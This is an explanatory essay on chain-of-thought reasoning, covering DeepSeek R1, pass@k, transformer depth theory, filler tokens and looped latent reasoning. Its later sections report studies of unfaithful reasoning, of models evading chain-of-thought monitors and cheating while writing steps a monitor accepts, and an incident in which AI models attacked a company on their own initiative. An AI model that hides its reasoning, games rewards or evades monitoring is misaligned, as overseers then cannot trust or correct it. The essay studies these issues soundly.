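DeepSeek also used the 800,000 examples to fine-tune smaller open models, a technique called distillation. It did not train these models with reinforcement learning. A Qwen model with 32 billion weights scored 72.6% on AIME 2024 after distillation. The same base model scored 47.0% when DeepSeek instead trained it with more than 10,000 updates of reinforcement learning.

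So imitating written steps, the oldest of the methods, still worked very well when the steps were good. Guo and colleagues suggest that human solutions make worse training material because they often leave out the checking and rethinking. The smallest distilled model has 1.5 billion weights, as many as the largest GPT-2 that Hendrycks and colleagues tested. It solved 83.9% of a 500-problem sample of MATH, while GPT-2 solved 5.3% of the full test set when it wrote out its steps. The new model was also pretrained on far more mathematics, so the solutions it imitated don't explain the whole improvement, but a model of this size can clearly follow a long chain of thought.

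Distillation needs a stronger model to copy from, however. Someone has to train that model first, and DeepSeek did so by reinforcement learning.

### What DeepSeek could not get to work

The same training failed on the two smaller models that DeepSeek tried first, which had 7 billion and 16 billion weights. Their replies became longer but repetitive, and their AIME scores did not improve meaningfully. The gains appeared only when DeepSeek moved to models with 32, 230 and 671 billion weights. This resembles the 2022 finding that small models did worse when prompted to write out steps.

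The method also worked on a small model specialised in mathematics. Guo and colleagues later applied it to Qwen2-Math-7B, which then scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for the version that Qwen's developers had tuned to follow instructions. A model apparently needs to be able to solve enough of the problems before this training, and either size or suitable pretraining can provide that ability.

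DeepSeek also reported failures with two methods that many researchers had expected to work. One was rewarding individual steps, but it was hard to define a step in general reasoning and to tell whether a step was correct. The other was tree search in the style of AlphaGo, which explores many continuations of a partial solution. Text allows far more continuations than Go allows moves, and DeepSeek could not train a model to evaluate unfinished solutions reliably enough. It added that these failures do not show that either method cannot work.

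DeepSeek did little reinforcement learning on software engineering tasks because testing a change to a large program takes a long time. R1 solved 49.2% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, compared with 42.0% for DeepSeek-V3.

DeepSeek puts the computing cost at $202,000 for R1-Zero and $294,000 for the whole project, assuming a rental price of $2 per GPU hour. These figures exclude earlier experiments and the pretraining of the base model, so reinforcement learning was cheap only for a company that already had a very capable model.

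### New ability, or ability the model already had?

R1-Zero learned to solve problems that its base model usually got wrong. Reinforcement learning may have taught the model to do something new, or made it do more reliably what it could already do occasionally.

Researchers often test this with a measure called pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts is right. If a model solves a certain problem with probability p on each attempt, then

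> pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

and the score on a test is the average over its problems. Suppose that a base model solves each of two problems 10% of the time, and that after training it solves the first 90% of the time and the second never.

| | Pass@1 | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10% | 99.9% |
| Trained model | 45% | 50% |

The trained model is much better for someone who wants one answer, but it can reach only one of the two solutions that the base model can reach.

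Yue and colleagues found this kind of crossover in 2025 when they compared several base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning on checkable answers. The trained versions did better when each model had one or a few attempts, but with many attempts the base models caught up and often overtook them. Yue and colleagues concluded that this training mostly makes a model better at finding solutions it could already reach, and narrows the range of what it tries. In their experiments, distillation from a stronger model extended that range.

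Karan and Du reached a similar conclusion the same year without training anything. They sampled from a base model in a way that favours solutions the model already gives a high probability. In effect, the method raises each whole solution's probability to a power. If one solution is twice as probable as another and the power is 4, it becomes 16 times as probable. On several tests, the first answer from this procedure was about as good as a GRPO-trained model's, and sometimes better. The procedure takes much more computation per answer, but the results suggest that the base model's probabilities already contain much of what the training brings out.

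One objection to pass@k is that a model can succeed by guessing if it gets enough attempts. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing has a 64% chance of producing the right answer at least once in 1,024 attempts. Yue and colleagues therefore checked some of the base models' successful solutions by hand. They found sound reasoning even on hard problems, so luck does not explain the whole result.

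Evidence that reinforcement learning can add new abilities comes from longer training. In 2025, Liu and colleagues at Nvidia trained a small model for more than 2,000 updates on a wide mixture of tasks, including logic puzzles. They reported that the trained model could solve some problems that the starting model failed however many attempts it made. The gains were greatest on the kinds of task where the starting model had been weakest. The starting model was a distilled version of R1, so the result shows what further training can add to such a model but not what a purely pretrained model can learn.

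These findings may conflict less than they seem to. Suppose a model gets each step of a solution right half the time, and training raises this to 90%.

| Length of solution | Before, one attempt | Before, 1,024 attempts | After, one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 0.1% | 63% | 35% |
| 20 steps | 0.0001% | 0.1% | 12% |

On the ten-step problem, training seems only to have brought out an existing ability, because the untrained model succeeds with enough attempts. On the twenty-step problem, the ability looks new, even though the model has improved in the same way in both cases. Whether an ability looks new therefore depends partly on how long the test's solutions are and how many attempts the researchers allow.

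Both accounts are also consistent with how GRPO works. If a model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, a group of 16 contains a success only about 0.16% of the time, so the model can learn very little from that problem directly. But practice on easier problems may raise its success rate on the harder one until it can learn from that one too. This could happen in a long training run but not in a short one.

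DeepSeek's results fall somewhere between the two positions. R1's accuracy on AIME 2024 rises from 79.8% with one attempt to 90.0% with 64, so even after training it can solve some problems only unreliably. Guo and colleagues attribute much of R1-Zero's success to its base model, which had been trained on a great deal of mathematics and code, and they describe reinforcement learning as unlocking its potential. They also acknowledge that some web pages in the pretraining data contained answers written by OpenAI's models. They ran their experiment with Qwen2-Math-7B partly as a check on this, because that model came out in August 2024, before o1. Its improvement shows that a model can benefit from reinforcement learning without having been trained on the output of an earlier reasoning model.

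The difference matters little to most users, who want one good answer and can't check a thousand, but it matters more for predicting how far the method can go. If training only makes existing abilities reliable, new abilities have to come from better base models.

### The 2021 proposal and the 2025 method

Nye and colleagues had proposed this kind of training in a few sentences at the end of the scratchpad paper. R1-Zero is the better model to compare with their proposal, because OpenAI disclosed little about o1.

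| Nye and colleagues, 2021 | R1-Zero, 2025 |
|---|---|
| Use reinforcement learning in place of steps that people design | The same |
| Reward correct answers | The same, with a further reward for using the tags |
| Make the reward inversely proportional to the scratchpad's length | No penalty for length, only an upper limit |
| Let the model discover what to write | The same, starting from a model that had read many worked solutions |
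| Hope that a method learned on one task carries over to another | Strong results across maths, code and science, but weak writing |

The clearest difference is in how length affects the reward. R1 solved far more of the 2024 competition problems than GPT-4o, but dividing the reward by the number of tokens would have given GPT-4o's short answers about five times R1's average reward.

Under both plans, people should also not have to write the steps. DeepSeek did without human-written steps during reinforcement learning, but its base model had already been trained on mathematics and code, much of it written by people. The weaker models of 2021, like DeepSeek's first small models, would have produced few correct solutions to hard problems, leaving little for a reward to reinforce.

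Nye and colleagues hoped for a general skill, and this hope has been partly fulfilled. R1-Zero was trained on questions with checkable answers, yet it scored 82.3% on FRAMES, a test of answering questions from long documents, compared with 73.3% for DeepSeek-V3. But on AlpacaEval, which tests general requests, R1-Zero scored 24.7 and DeepSeek-V3 scored 70.0.

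## Computation in written text and computation inside the network

R1 solved hard problems by writing thousands of tokens before it answered. Those tokens might help because they store results that the model reads later, or because producing them gives the network more time to compute. If computing time were all that mattered, a network with extra computation built in could solve the same problems without writing them. Researchers had been designing such networks since 2014.

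### Why a fixed stack of layers runs out

A result can only move up through the layers until the model writes it down. The written result then becomes input to the bottom layer. If each operation takes one layer, a network of L layers can chain at most L dependent operations in one pass, and at most about L × T if it writes T tokens.

Suppose five cups, A to E, stand in a row and someone reads out a series of rearrangements. Each rearrangement lists, for every place in the new row, where its cup was in the old row.

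| Rearrangement | Row afterwards |
|---|---|
| (start) | A B C D E |
| 2 1 3 4 5 | B A C D E |
| 2 3 4 5 1 | A C D E B |
| 1 2 3 5 4 | A C D B E |

The order of the rearrangements matters, so a model can't just count how often each one occurs. It can write the new row after each rearrangement, which takes one easy lookup per letter. For 20 rearrangements of a five-letter row, it writes 100 letters, so a four-layer network runs about 400 layers in sequence.

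Two neighbouring rearrangements combine into a single one, so a network could shorten the work by combining all the pairs at the same time, then combining the results in pairs, and so on. A series of 1,000 takes ten such rounds. A deep network might therefore follow quite a long series without writing anything, provided that training finds this method. But the number of rounds grows with the series while the number of layers stays fixed, and complexity theorists believe that no method avoids this limit.

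### What the proofs establish

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, and Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, turned this argument into theorems. They asked which problems a transformer of fixed depth could solve for inputs of every length n, given the best possible weights, and compared the answer with standard classes of problems:

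- TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits with a fixed number of layers can solve, if the number of gates grows no faster than a power of n and a gate may take a majority vote among any number of inputs.
- AC⁰ is the smaller class that remains without the voting gates. Such circuits can't even tell whether a long string contains an odd number of ones.
- L contains the problems that a computer can solve with working memory proportional to the logarithm of n.
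- P contains the problems that a computer can solve in a time that grows as a power of n.

| Written steps | Merrill and Sabharwal | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing outside TC⁰ (an earlier result) | Nothing outside AC⁰ or TC⁰, depending on numerical precision |
| About log n | Nothing outside L | The same limits as with no steps |
| About n | Everything a finite-state machine can recognise, including the cup problem | The same |
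| A power of n | Exactly P | Exactly P/poly, a class that contains P |

A logarithmic number of steps adds little because it allows so few possible scratchpads. Ten tokens that can each be 0 or 1 make only 1,024 different texts, and a circuit can check all of them in parallel and keep the consistent one. Merrill and Sabharwal could not identify any concrete reasoning problem on which so few steps would help.

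For longer scratchpads, Li and colleagues represent a calculation as a circuit and have the model write the output of one gate per token. Information attached to each position in the text specifies the next gate and the two earlier values it needs. Attention fetches those values, the rest of the layer computes the result, and the model writes it as a token that later gates can use. A transformer with T steps can therefore carry out any circuit of T gates. Merrill and Sabharwal use a similar construction for a Turing machine, the standard idealised computer, writing one token per machine step.

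Merrill and Sabharwal assume that the precision of the network's numbers grows slowly with the length of the text. To prove what written steps make possible, they also use an idealised form of attention and slightly modify the usual normalisation of values between layers. Their limits on what transformers can do hold without these last two changes. Li and colleagues keep the precision constant in their main result, as real hardware does, but allow a different network for each input length, so their result gives P/poly rather than P.

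The claim that steps add power also depends partly on unproven conjectures. For the cup problem, it requires that TC⁰ is smaller than the class NC¹, which most theorists believe but nobody has proved. But with constant precision, Li and colleagues need no conjecture to show that polynomially many steps add power, because the weakness of AC⁰ circuits has been proved. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) reports that essentially all known results still place transformers without written steps inside TC⁰, while those with unlimited steps can simulate any Turing machine.

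None of this shows that training will produce the right weights. Li and colleagues tested that by training small transformers from scratch on four problems, including one that involved rearranging five objects. Without written steps, accuracy on this problem was mostly about 20%, no better than guessing one of five numbers. With written steps, the models solved it well if they had more than a small minimum number of layers.

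In a control condition, the models learned to predict the same partial results but could not read them back as input. They still failed on the rearrangements, which ruled out the explanation that worked steps merely supply more information during training. They did well at adding numbers modulo 7, which a network can do in parallel, though written steps helped there too when the sequence was long. The retraining experiment by Nye and colleagues had pointed to the same conclusion in 2021.

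### Dots in place of words

According to Li and colleagues, Wei and colleagues' row of dots failed because dots return no result to the bottom layer. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham and colleagues, 2023) also reports no benefit from replacing written steps with such filler tokens in a commercial model.

Dots can't make the chain of dependent operations longer, but each one gives the network another place to work in parallel. Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, trained a transformer with 34 million weights and four layers on a problem suited to parallel work. The model receives a list of digit pairs and has to decide whether it contains three pairs whose first digits add up to a multiple of 10 and whose second digits do too. In the list 01, 10, 73 and 27, the last three qualify, because 1 + 7 + 2 and 0 + 3 + 7 both make 10.

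The network can add 01 and 10 at one dot and 10 and 73 at another, and the next layer can check whether any remaining pair completes a sum. With 12 pairs there are 66 such additions, all independent of each other. The model reached 100% accuracy with dots, but its accuracy without them was low even after five times as much training.

But the model had to learn this from examples that wrote out the independent additions. When Pfau and colleagues trained it on examples in which later steps depended on earlier ones, as they do in most human explanations, it did not learn to use the dots. They concluded that language models of 2024 were unlikely to benefit from filler, but warned that larger models might.

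Larger models now do, without any training for it. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) placed dots, counting sequences or the alphabet between a question and its answer. These are its results for DeepSeek V3, which has had no reinforcement learning on chains of thought.

| Task | No filler | With filler |
|---|---|---|
| The age at which Mozart died, plus 93 | 54% | 72% |
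| The atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon, added | 21.1% | 24.1% |
| The last letter of the capital of Haryana | 61% | 70% |
| A short system of equations | 31.1% | 61.0% |

Kimi K2, an open model with a trillion weights, also roughly doubled its score on the equations, from 18.4% to 36.4%. A third large model, Qwen 3, improved slightly on the letters but not on the additions. Scrambled sequences worked less well than orderly ones, and filler placed before the question did not help, presumably because the model had no question to work on yet.

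Brauer and colleagues then applied a model's output stage to its internal state at each dot to see which token that state was closest to. In the atomic number problem, the first number (74 for tungsten) tended to appear at the early dots, the second (6 for carbon) at later ones, and the sum (80) in the last layers just before the answer. When the model got the answer wrong, both numbers usually still appeared but the sum did not.

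To check whether the answer depends on these states, they copied the states at the dots from one question into another. On the simplest task, the answer to the question the states came from rose from about 96th to about 11th among the model's candidate tokens, and the model gave that answer in 13% of cases.

With the dots, the intermediate values for the equations appeared layer by layer in the same order as when the model answered at once, but spread across more positions. When the model wrote its steps in words, each value appeared just before the model wrote it. The dots thus seem to allow more parallel computation in a single pass without adding sequential steps, as the theory predicts.

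### Search traces from the wrong maze

Written steps may look meaningful and still do no more than the dots do. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) tested this with mazes of 30 by 30 cells. They trained transformers with about 380 million weights from scratch to write a search trace and then a path to the goal. The traces came from A*, a standard search algorithm that repeatedly explores the cell with the lowest sum of steps taken so far and estimated steps remaining. A program could check every line of a trace, which is impossible with reasoning in ordinary language.

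The researchers trained some models on shuffled data, in which each maze kept its correct path but had the trace from a different maze. The table shows the share of 1,000 test mazes for which each model found a valid path. The "cave" mazes come from a random walk and contain loops and open chambers, unlike the branching mazes in the first three rows.

| Training mazes | Traces in training | Same kind of maze | Cave mazes |
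|---|---|---|---|
| Branching | None | 10.0% | 0.1% |
| Branching | Correct | 79.9% | 0.0% |
| Branching | From another maze | 83.3% | 11.7% |
| Randomly placed walls | Correct | 56.2% | 62.1% |
| Randomly placed walls | From another maze | 89.1% | 95.4% |

On branching mazes, wrong traces did about as well as correct ones and far better than no traces. On mazes with randomly placed walls, wrong traces did much better than correct ones. When the researchers swapped only some of the traces, accuracy fell and then recovered as the share of swapped traces rose. They inferred that consistency among the traces matters more than correctness.

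A model that imitates swapped traces perfectly writes text that contains no information about the maze it is solving. The computation that solves the maze must then happen in the network's internal states while it writes, much as it does with the dots. This is possible because the network may have enough layers to solve a maze of fixed size, whereas the theorems concern inputs that grow without limit. The result also comes from models trained on one narrow task, and it doesn't apply to problems like the cup rearrangements, where a small network fails unless it can read the partial results back. Written steps can supply partial results that the model needs, or they can accompany computation that happens internally, and a correct answer doesn't show which occurred.

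Even the models trained on correct traces did not always need them. On branching mazes, nearly 98% of their correct paths came after a valid trace, but on the hardest mazes, which were longer than any in training, only 52% did. For the model trained on mazes with randomly placed walls, reinforcement learning on the final path alone raised accuracy on such mazes from 56.2% to 89.1% but lowered the share of correct paths with a valid trace from 81.1% to 43.4%. That share hardly changed in the other model. Uesato and colleagues had already found in 2022 that rewarding final answers leaves more faulty steps in correct solutions to maths problems.

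Trace length was also an unreliable guide to difficulty. The rank correlation between the length of the model's trace and the length of the A* search was 0.98 on the kind of maze used in training, but only 0.02 on unfamiliar mazes.

### Networks that repeat their own layers

The rival approach keeps the extra computation inside the network. The Neural Turing Machine of 2014 gave a network a separate memory that it could read and write while calculating. In 2016 Alex Graves proposed adaptive computation time, which lets a recurrent network repeat its update before moving on to the next input. After each round the network produces a halting value between 0 and 1, and it stops once the sum of these values reaches about 1. If the values are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.6, it stops after three rounds and averages the three states with weights 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. The last weight is 0.3 rather than 0.6 so that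 the weights add up to 1. A "ponder cost" in training penalises extra rounds, much as the reward that Nye and colleagues proposed would have penalised long scratchpads.

The Universal Transformer (Dehghani and colleagues, 2019) applies the same layer weights repeatedly and uses Graves's rule to decide when to stop. *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026) compares such designs with written steps and with two hybrids. Pause tokens are similar to the filler dots, but the model is trained with them. Coconut, by Hao and colleagues, feeds the network's internal state back as input in place of a token, which researchers call latent reasoning.

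| Method | What returns to the lower layers | Does the input get longer? |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | The written token | Yes |
| Pause tokens | Nothing new | Yes |
| Coconut | An internal state | Yes |
| Universal Transformer | Internal states, several times per token | No |

Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, trained the best-known recent example, a language model with 3.5 billion weights. Its opening layers P turn the text x into a representation e. A core R then updates a state s, which starts as random numbers, and closing layers C turn the final state into probabilities for the next token:

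> e = P(x), sᵢ = R(e, sᵢ₋₁) for i = 1 to r, p = C(sᵣ)

The opening and closing parts have two layers each and the core has four, so looping the core r times gives a depth of 2 + 4r + 2. With 32 loops, the eight layers give an effective depth of 132. During training, the researchers chose the number of loops at random, with an average of 32, so that users could later raise or lower it.

They argue that it is wasteful to force all of a network's reasoning through one word at a time. In their own model, a token can carry at most 16 bits, because the vocabulary has 65,536 (2¹⁶) tokens, while the state passed from one loop to the next has 5,280 numbers for each position. Such a state might also hold several lines of thought at once, or things like spatial intuition that are hard to put into words.

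More loops improved the scores. They soon stopped helping on OpenBookQA, a set of questions about elementary science, but the model benefited from many more on the grade-school math problems of GSM8K. At the highest settings it used as much computation per answer as a model with 50 billion weights, which does not mean its answers were as good. Geiping and colleagues call the model a proof of concept. They had the resources for only one large training run, with data weighted towards code and mathematics.

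Geiping and colleagues list further advantages of latent reasoning over written steps. They say that chain-of-thought reasoning requires long demonstrations for training, while latent reasoning does not. However, DeepSeek had trained R1-Zero without such demonstrations a month earlier, although its base model had read many worked solutions. They also say that latent reasoning needs less memory because the text stays short. *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) points out that standard software stores separate values for every loop, so 32 loops need 32 times the memory of one pass through the looped layers, and that each loop also delays the answer. Geiping and colleagues say that loops can share this memory in their model.

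Looping also makes training harder. Repeated updates can become unstable, and Geiping and colleagues found that their model needed a particular arrangement of normalisation steps to train at scale. To save memory, they adjusted the weights using only the last eight loops. Written steps avoid these problems because they don't require changes to the network. Geiping and colleagues acknowledge that looping is not the dominant approach, but note that researchers have rediscovered it in every decade.

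### GPT-6 Astra and recurrent depth

In September 2026, The Information reported that OpenAI had used recurrent depth in GPT-6 Astra, its new leading model. TechRadar's *GPT-6 is here, but what if we just said 'no thanks'* quotes a claim that the technique "obscures some or all of the AI's reasoning". Kahn (2026) reports in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed* that the technique applies to part of the model and reduces the computation needed for each prompt.

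OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and several colleagues objected that the report had caused undue alarm. They said OpenAI had limited its use of looped layers to keep the model's reasoning legible. Pachocki also wrote that monitoring chains of thought may become harder for reasons unrelated to such architectural changes, and that OpenAI would share more details later. At the launch, he promised that OpenAI would "withhold scaling until we can regain enough confidence" if monitoring deteriorated beyond a certain level (TechRadar, *Why is there so much worry about OpenAI Astra*).

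Sebastian Raschka, who writes technical explanations of language models, thinks The Information may have misunderstood the method. Looping layers adds computation before each token, just as ordinary layers do, and does not remove the written chain of thought. A model with more loops may need to write fewer steps, but the same may be true of a larger model.

Raschka is right about the mechanism, since nobody can read the 96 layers of GPT-3 as text either. But loops let a developer increase this unreadable depth without adding weights, and OpenAI has not disclosed how many loops Astra uses. Several of the critics Kahn interviewed worried less about Astra itself than that other companies would copy the technique and take it further, until models reason without leaving any readable steps. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be crossing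 "one of the few redlines" in the industry.

### How much fits into a single pass

*Measuring no CoT math time horizon*, a December 2025 post by Ryan Greenblatt for the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, measures what models can do without written steps by how long the same problems take people. The models had to answer easy maths problems immediately. A model's time horizon is the length of problem, in human working time, that it gets right half the time. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 3.5 minutes, and the horizon had doubled about every nine months across successive models. At that rate, a leading model in September 2026 would have a time horizon of about seven minutes.

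The human times are uncertain, because Greenblatt had Opus 4.5 itself estimate how long a typical AIME entrant would need. He thought the estimates were roughly reasonable but would have preferred timing people. Errors that affect all problems equally would change the 3.5 minutes but not the doubling time. The figure also applies only to maths, and the time a person needs is a poor measure of serial depth, since a network may recall or compute in parallel what a person works out step by step.

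He also found that repeating the problem in the prompt substantially improved the results. Like filler, the repetition adds no new information but gives the network more positions in which to compute.

### What a reader can learn from the steps

Written steps let a person see where a calculation went wrong and let a company check what an AI agent is doing. In July 2026, OpenAI's models attacked the company Hugging Face on their own initiative. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, said that reading the models' chains of thought was one of the only ways to reconstruct what had happened. Such checks work only if the steps reflect what led to the model's actions, a property researchers call faithfulness.

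Brauer and colleagues summarise several studies that have found gaps between a model's written reasoning and how it reached its answer. Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that a hidden bias in a prompt's examples could sway a model's answers, while its explanations gave plausible reasons that didn't mention the bias. Arcuschin and colleagues found similar after-the-fact justifications in ordinary comparison questions, without planting a bias. Chen and colleagues gave reasoning models hints to the answer. In many settings, the models mentioned the hints they used less than 20% of the time, though in some settings they did so much more often.

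Lanham and colleagues tested whether a model's answer depends on its written steps by cutting chains of thought short or inserting mistakes, then checking whether the final answer changed. The results varied widely between tasks, and a large gain in accuracy from written steps did not reliably mean that the answer depended on them. The dependence was strongest on a set of logic questions and on AQuA, the algebra problems that Ling and colleagues collected in 2017. The model did poorly on both without steps, which may explain the dependence.

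A model can fail one of these tests and pass the other. Suppose that a hint points to option C, and the model writes a calculation that leads to C without mentioning the hint, then bases its answer on that calculation. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability* (2025) argues on such grounds that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning a hint. The paper tests this on chains that failed the hint test, replacing each with three dots and counting it as faithful if the answer changed. In the example, a changed answer would show that the steps mattered, but they would still omit the main reason the model favoured C.

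The serial-depth argument suggests that the text should be most informative when a problem needs a longer chain of operations than the network has layers, because some intermediate results then have to pass through the written tokens. If the problem fits into a single pass, the model can work out the answer internally and write almost anything. Consistent with this, Emmons and colleagues found that models struggle to evade a monitor on tasks that require written reasoning, unless they get significant help. Fewer tasks require written reasoning as models gain more layers or loops, or become able to complete longer tasks without written steps.

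Written steps may mislead a reader even when the model relies on them. Baker and colleagues trained a model with a strong penalty whenever a monitor found signs of cheating in its chain of thought. The model learned to keep cheating while writing steps that the monitor accepted.

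## Which signs were visible before 2022, and how well they predicted

At the end of 2021, there were at least seven reasons to think that written intermediate steps would become important. Several of them had applied equally well to the Neural Turing Machine of 2014, a network with a separate memory. It attracted a lot of interest but never became a standard way to build language models. The signs that the two ideas shared can't explain why only written steps lasted.

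| Possible sign | When a reader could have seen it | Did the Neural Turing Machine show it? |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy falls sharply without the new component | Late 2021 | Yes |
| The gain grows with model size | November 2021, for addition | Not in the 2014 experiments |
| The gain grows with training data | November 2021, for tracing programs | No comparable test |
| Several groups find the idea separately | 2020 and 2021 | Yes |
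| A known limit of existing networks explains the gain | 2020 | Yes |
| The idea works with existing networks | 2020 | No |
| The researchers name a next step that later works | Named in 2021, confirmed in 2024 and 2025 | Partly |

### Large losses, larger models and more data

In three studies from late 2021, models were much less accurate when they answered without intermediate steps. Cobbe and colleagues tested grade-school math problems, Recchia tested long division, and Nye and colleagues tested addition. In Cobbe's study, the model that answered directly also had no calculator, which may explain part of the drop.

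The Neural Turing Machine's separate memory made a similar difference in 2014. After training on sequences of up to 20 items, the model could copy much longer ones, while an ordinary recurrent network failed soon after the length passed 20. Comparisons like these show that a component matters for the task the researchers chose, but not how many other tasks need it.

Improvement with model size better distinguishes scratchpads from the Neural Turing Machines of 2014. With a scratchpad, Nye and colleagues' larger models did steadily better on long sums. AI companies were already building bigger models for other reasons, so a technique that benefited from size would improve without further work on it. Neural Turing Machines were small networks trained from scratch, and nobody was building ever larger pretrained versions of them.

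In *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), Gwern gave a reason to take such trends seriously. He argued that simple networks gain new abilities when developers make them very large and train them on varied data, although most researchers thought these abilities required complicated designs. A reader who accepted this in 2021 would have given extra weight to a method that improved with size and didn't change the network's design. Gwern called the hypothesis unpopular and thought it unlikely that many organisations would change their approach because of GPT-3. He was too pessimistic, as Google described PaLM, which had three times as many weights as GPT-3, less than two years later.

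The evidence on model size was also limited. It covered one task and models of up to a billion weights, and in the MATH study a slightly larger model had done worse with steps than without them. Wei and colleagues published the first broad comparison across model sizes in January 2022.

In the experiments on running Python programs, training on more programs helped the scratchpad model and hurt the one that answered directly. This is stronger evidence that the steps helped than a rising score alone. However, Python can generate unlimited correct traces, and in 2021 there was no similar source of reasoning in ordinary language. STaR offered one in March 2022 by having a model write its own solutions. The Neural Turing Machine could also be trained on unlimited computer-generated sequences, so plentiful data on an artificial task doesn't show that a method will work on language.

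### Separate discoveries and a shared explanation

In 2020, players and hobbyists got GPT-3 to write out its intermediate steps. Reynolds and McDonell, Recchia, and Nye and colleagues described versions of the idea in 2021. Gwern's *'inner monologue (AI)' directory* lists two more papers from that year, whose titles describe chaining prompts and reasoning through an "internal monologue".

Separate discovery of an idea may only mean that many people knew the problem. In October 2014, for example, the Neural Turing Machine appeared and researchers at Facebook published Memory Networks, both of which gave a network a memory to read from. More people could discover written steps, since even players of a text adventure could try them in an afternoon without training anything. Ideas that are this easy to try spread quickly, but many tricks for prompting GPT-3 were just as easy to try and are now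 forgotten.

Both ideas also had a good explanation. Nye and colleagues pointed to the limits of a single pass, and the designers of networks with extra memory or variable computing time had started from much the same problem. A scratchpad does a similar job to the Neural Turing Machine's memory, since the model writes results into the text and reads them back through attention. The researchers of 2014 had identified a real need, but that didn't show which solution would meet it.

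The explanation was more useful for predicting where steps would help. It implied that they should help with long calculations and do little for questions that depend on knowing a fact. *To CoT or not to CoT?* found roughly this pattern in 2024. A hobbyist had already noticed in 2020 that extra text helped GPT-3 with simple equations but not with rhymes.

### No new network, and a named next step

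Written steps needed no change to the network, so researchers could try them on each new model as soon as it was ready. Wei and colleagues used PaLM, GPT-3 and Codex as they were. By contrast, Neural Turing Machines and designs that vary how long a network computes had to compete with ordinary networks from the start of training. Of the seven signs, this compatibility with existing models best explains why written steps did better than the alternatives of the time.

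Leaving the answering model's design unchanged doesn't guarantee that a method will succeed. Step grading also left the design unchanged, and by the end of 2023 it had a plausible explanation, support from several groups and a large result on competition mathematics. DeepSeek nevertheless trained R1-Zero without it. A reader who relied on this set of signs would probably have expected step grading to become central too.

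Nye and colleagues suggested rewarding correct answers and letting the model find its own steps, which others later did. Most papers end with suggestions for further work, so a fair test has to count the suggestions that failed. In August 2021, Austin and colleagues, a group that overlapped with Nye's, had suspected that detailed execution data would make models better at writing programs, but in the scratchpad experiments it made the model worse. Both suggestions looked reasonable in 2021.

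The Neural Turing Machine's designers also published a promising improved version, the Differentiable Neural Computer, in *Nature* in 2016. A follow-up can work in the laboratory and still not lead to anything that other people adopt.

### The results in which steps did harm

In several 2021 results, intermediate steps failed to help or reduced performance. Writing out solutions lowered GPT-2's score on MATH, the scratchpad did worse than direct answering on Python tasks when training data was scarce, and intermediate results alone did not help Recchia's model.

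In each case the model had not learned to write the steps reliably. For the Python tasks, more data turned the loss into a gain in the same paper, and small "look" actions did the same for long division. In 2021 nobody had yet run a similar follow-up on MATH, so Hendrycks and colleagues could only hope that the harm would fade once models wrote more reliably, as they predicted. The prediction later proved right.

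By December 2021, the evidence justified an inexpensive test but left the outcome uncertain. The obvious test was to show the largest available models some detailed solutions in ordinary language, then compare their answers with the answers they gave directly. Wei and colleagues published that experiment in January 2022.

### How people received the scratchpad paper

Nye and colleagues posted their paper on 30 November 2021, and a version appeared in the Deep Learning for Code workshop at ICLR 2022, a leading machine learning conference. Workshops usually review papers more lightly than the main conference and welcome unfinished work, so acceptance is weak evidence of how important the reviewers thought the idea was. The workshop's page for the paper includes no reviews. A workshop on code suits the paper's experiments on running programs better than it suits a general method for reasoning.

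In the workshop abstract, Nye and colleagues called the result "an early indication of the potential power of intermediate computation within language models". This counts as a prediction with a known date, but it is vague, and researchers have an obvious reason to be hopeful about their own work.

Researchers took up the paper quickly. Wei and colleagues discussed it in January 2022, and STaR used its format for addition in March. In June, *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues, 2022) cited it when introducing Minerva, a Google model for mathematics and science. But all of these citations came after 2021, and some came from the same circle of people, including five of Minerva's 14 authors, who had also written the scratchpad paper. Their decision to keep working on the idea may be better evidence of what they expected than anything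 in an abstract.

Gwern's directory includes his own 2021 entry, "NN Inner Monologue", so he had a name for the practice before the term "chain of thought" became common. The title doesn't show how important he expected the practice to become. The directory has 19 entries dated 2021 and 38 dated 2022, though some are only loosely related to written steps. The doubling is consistent with rapidly growing interest, but Gwern could add old works at any time, so the list doesn't show what an observer would have noticed in 2021.

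### Forecasts for the MATH benchmark

The most precise public predictions from 2021 concern scores on MATH, not written steps themselves. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor who had helped create MATH, commissioned forecasts of the best scores on it and three other benchmarks through Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters according to the accuracy of their probabilities. The contest closed at the end of September, before the GSM8K and scratchpad papers appeared.

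When the forecasts were made, the best score on MATH was 6.9%. The forecasters' central estimate was 12.7% for 30 June 2022, and they expected more than 50% by 2025 (Steinhardt, 2022, *AI Forecasting One Year In*). Steinhardt was surprised by how high the 2025 estimate seemed. Google released Minerva's score of 50.3% on 30 June 2022, roughly three years before the forecasters expected a model to reach that level.

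Better-paid and more experienced forecasters also underestimated progress on MATH. Steinhardt had paid about $2,500 for a forecast of the 2026 score from the Samotsvety group, which he chose for its good track record. Minerva's score in 2022 was already around the 75th percentile of that forecast. Eli Lifland, who had published his own predictions, called his forecast for MATH "quite poor". Hypermind limited how wide a forecast could be, but Lifland thought the result would very likely have been above his 95th percentile even without that limit.

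The forecasters also underestimated progress on MMLU, a collection of exam questions, predicting 57.1% against a result of 67.5%. But they slightly overestimated progress on a test of recognising images altered to fool the network. A general tendency to underestimate AI progress therefore does not fully explain their large error on MATH.

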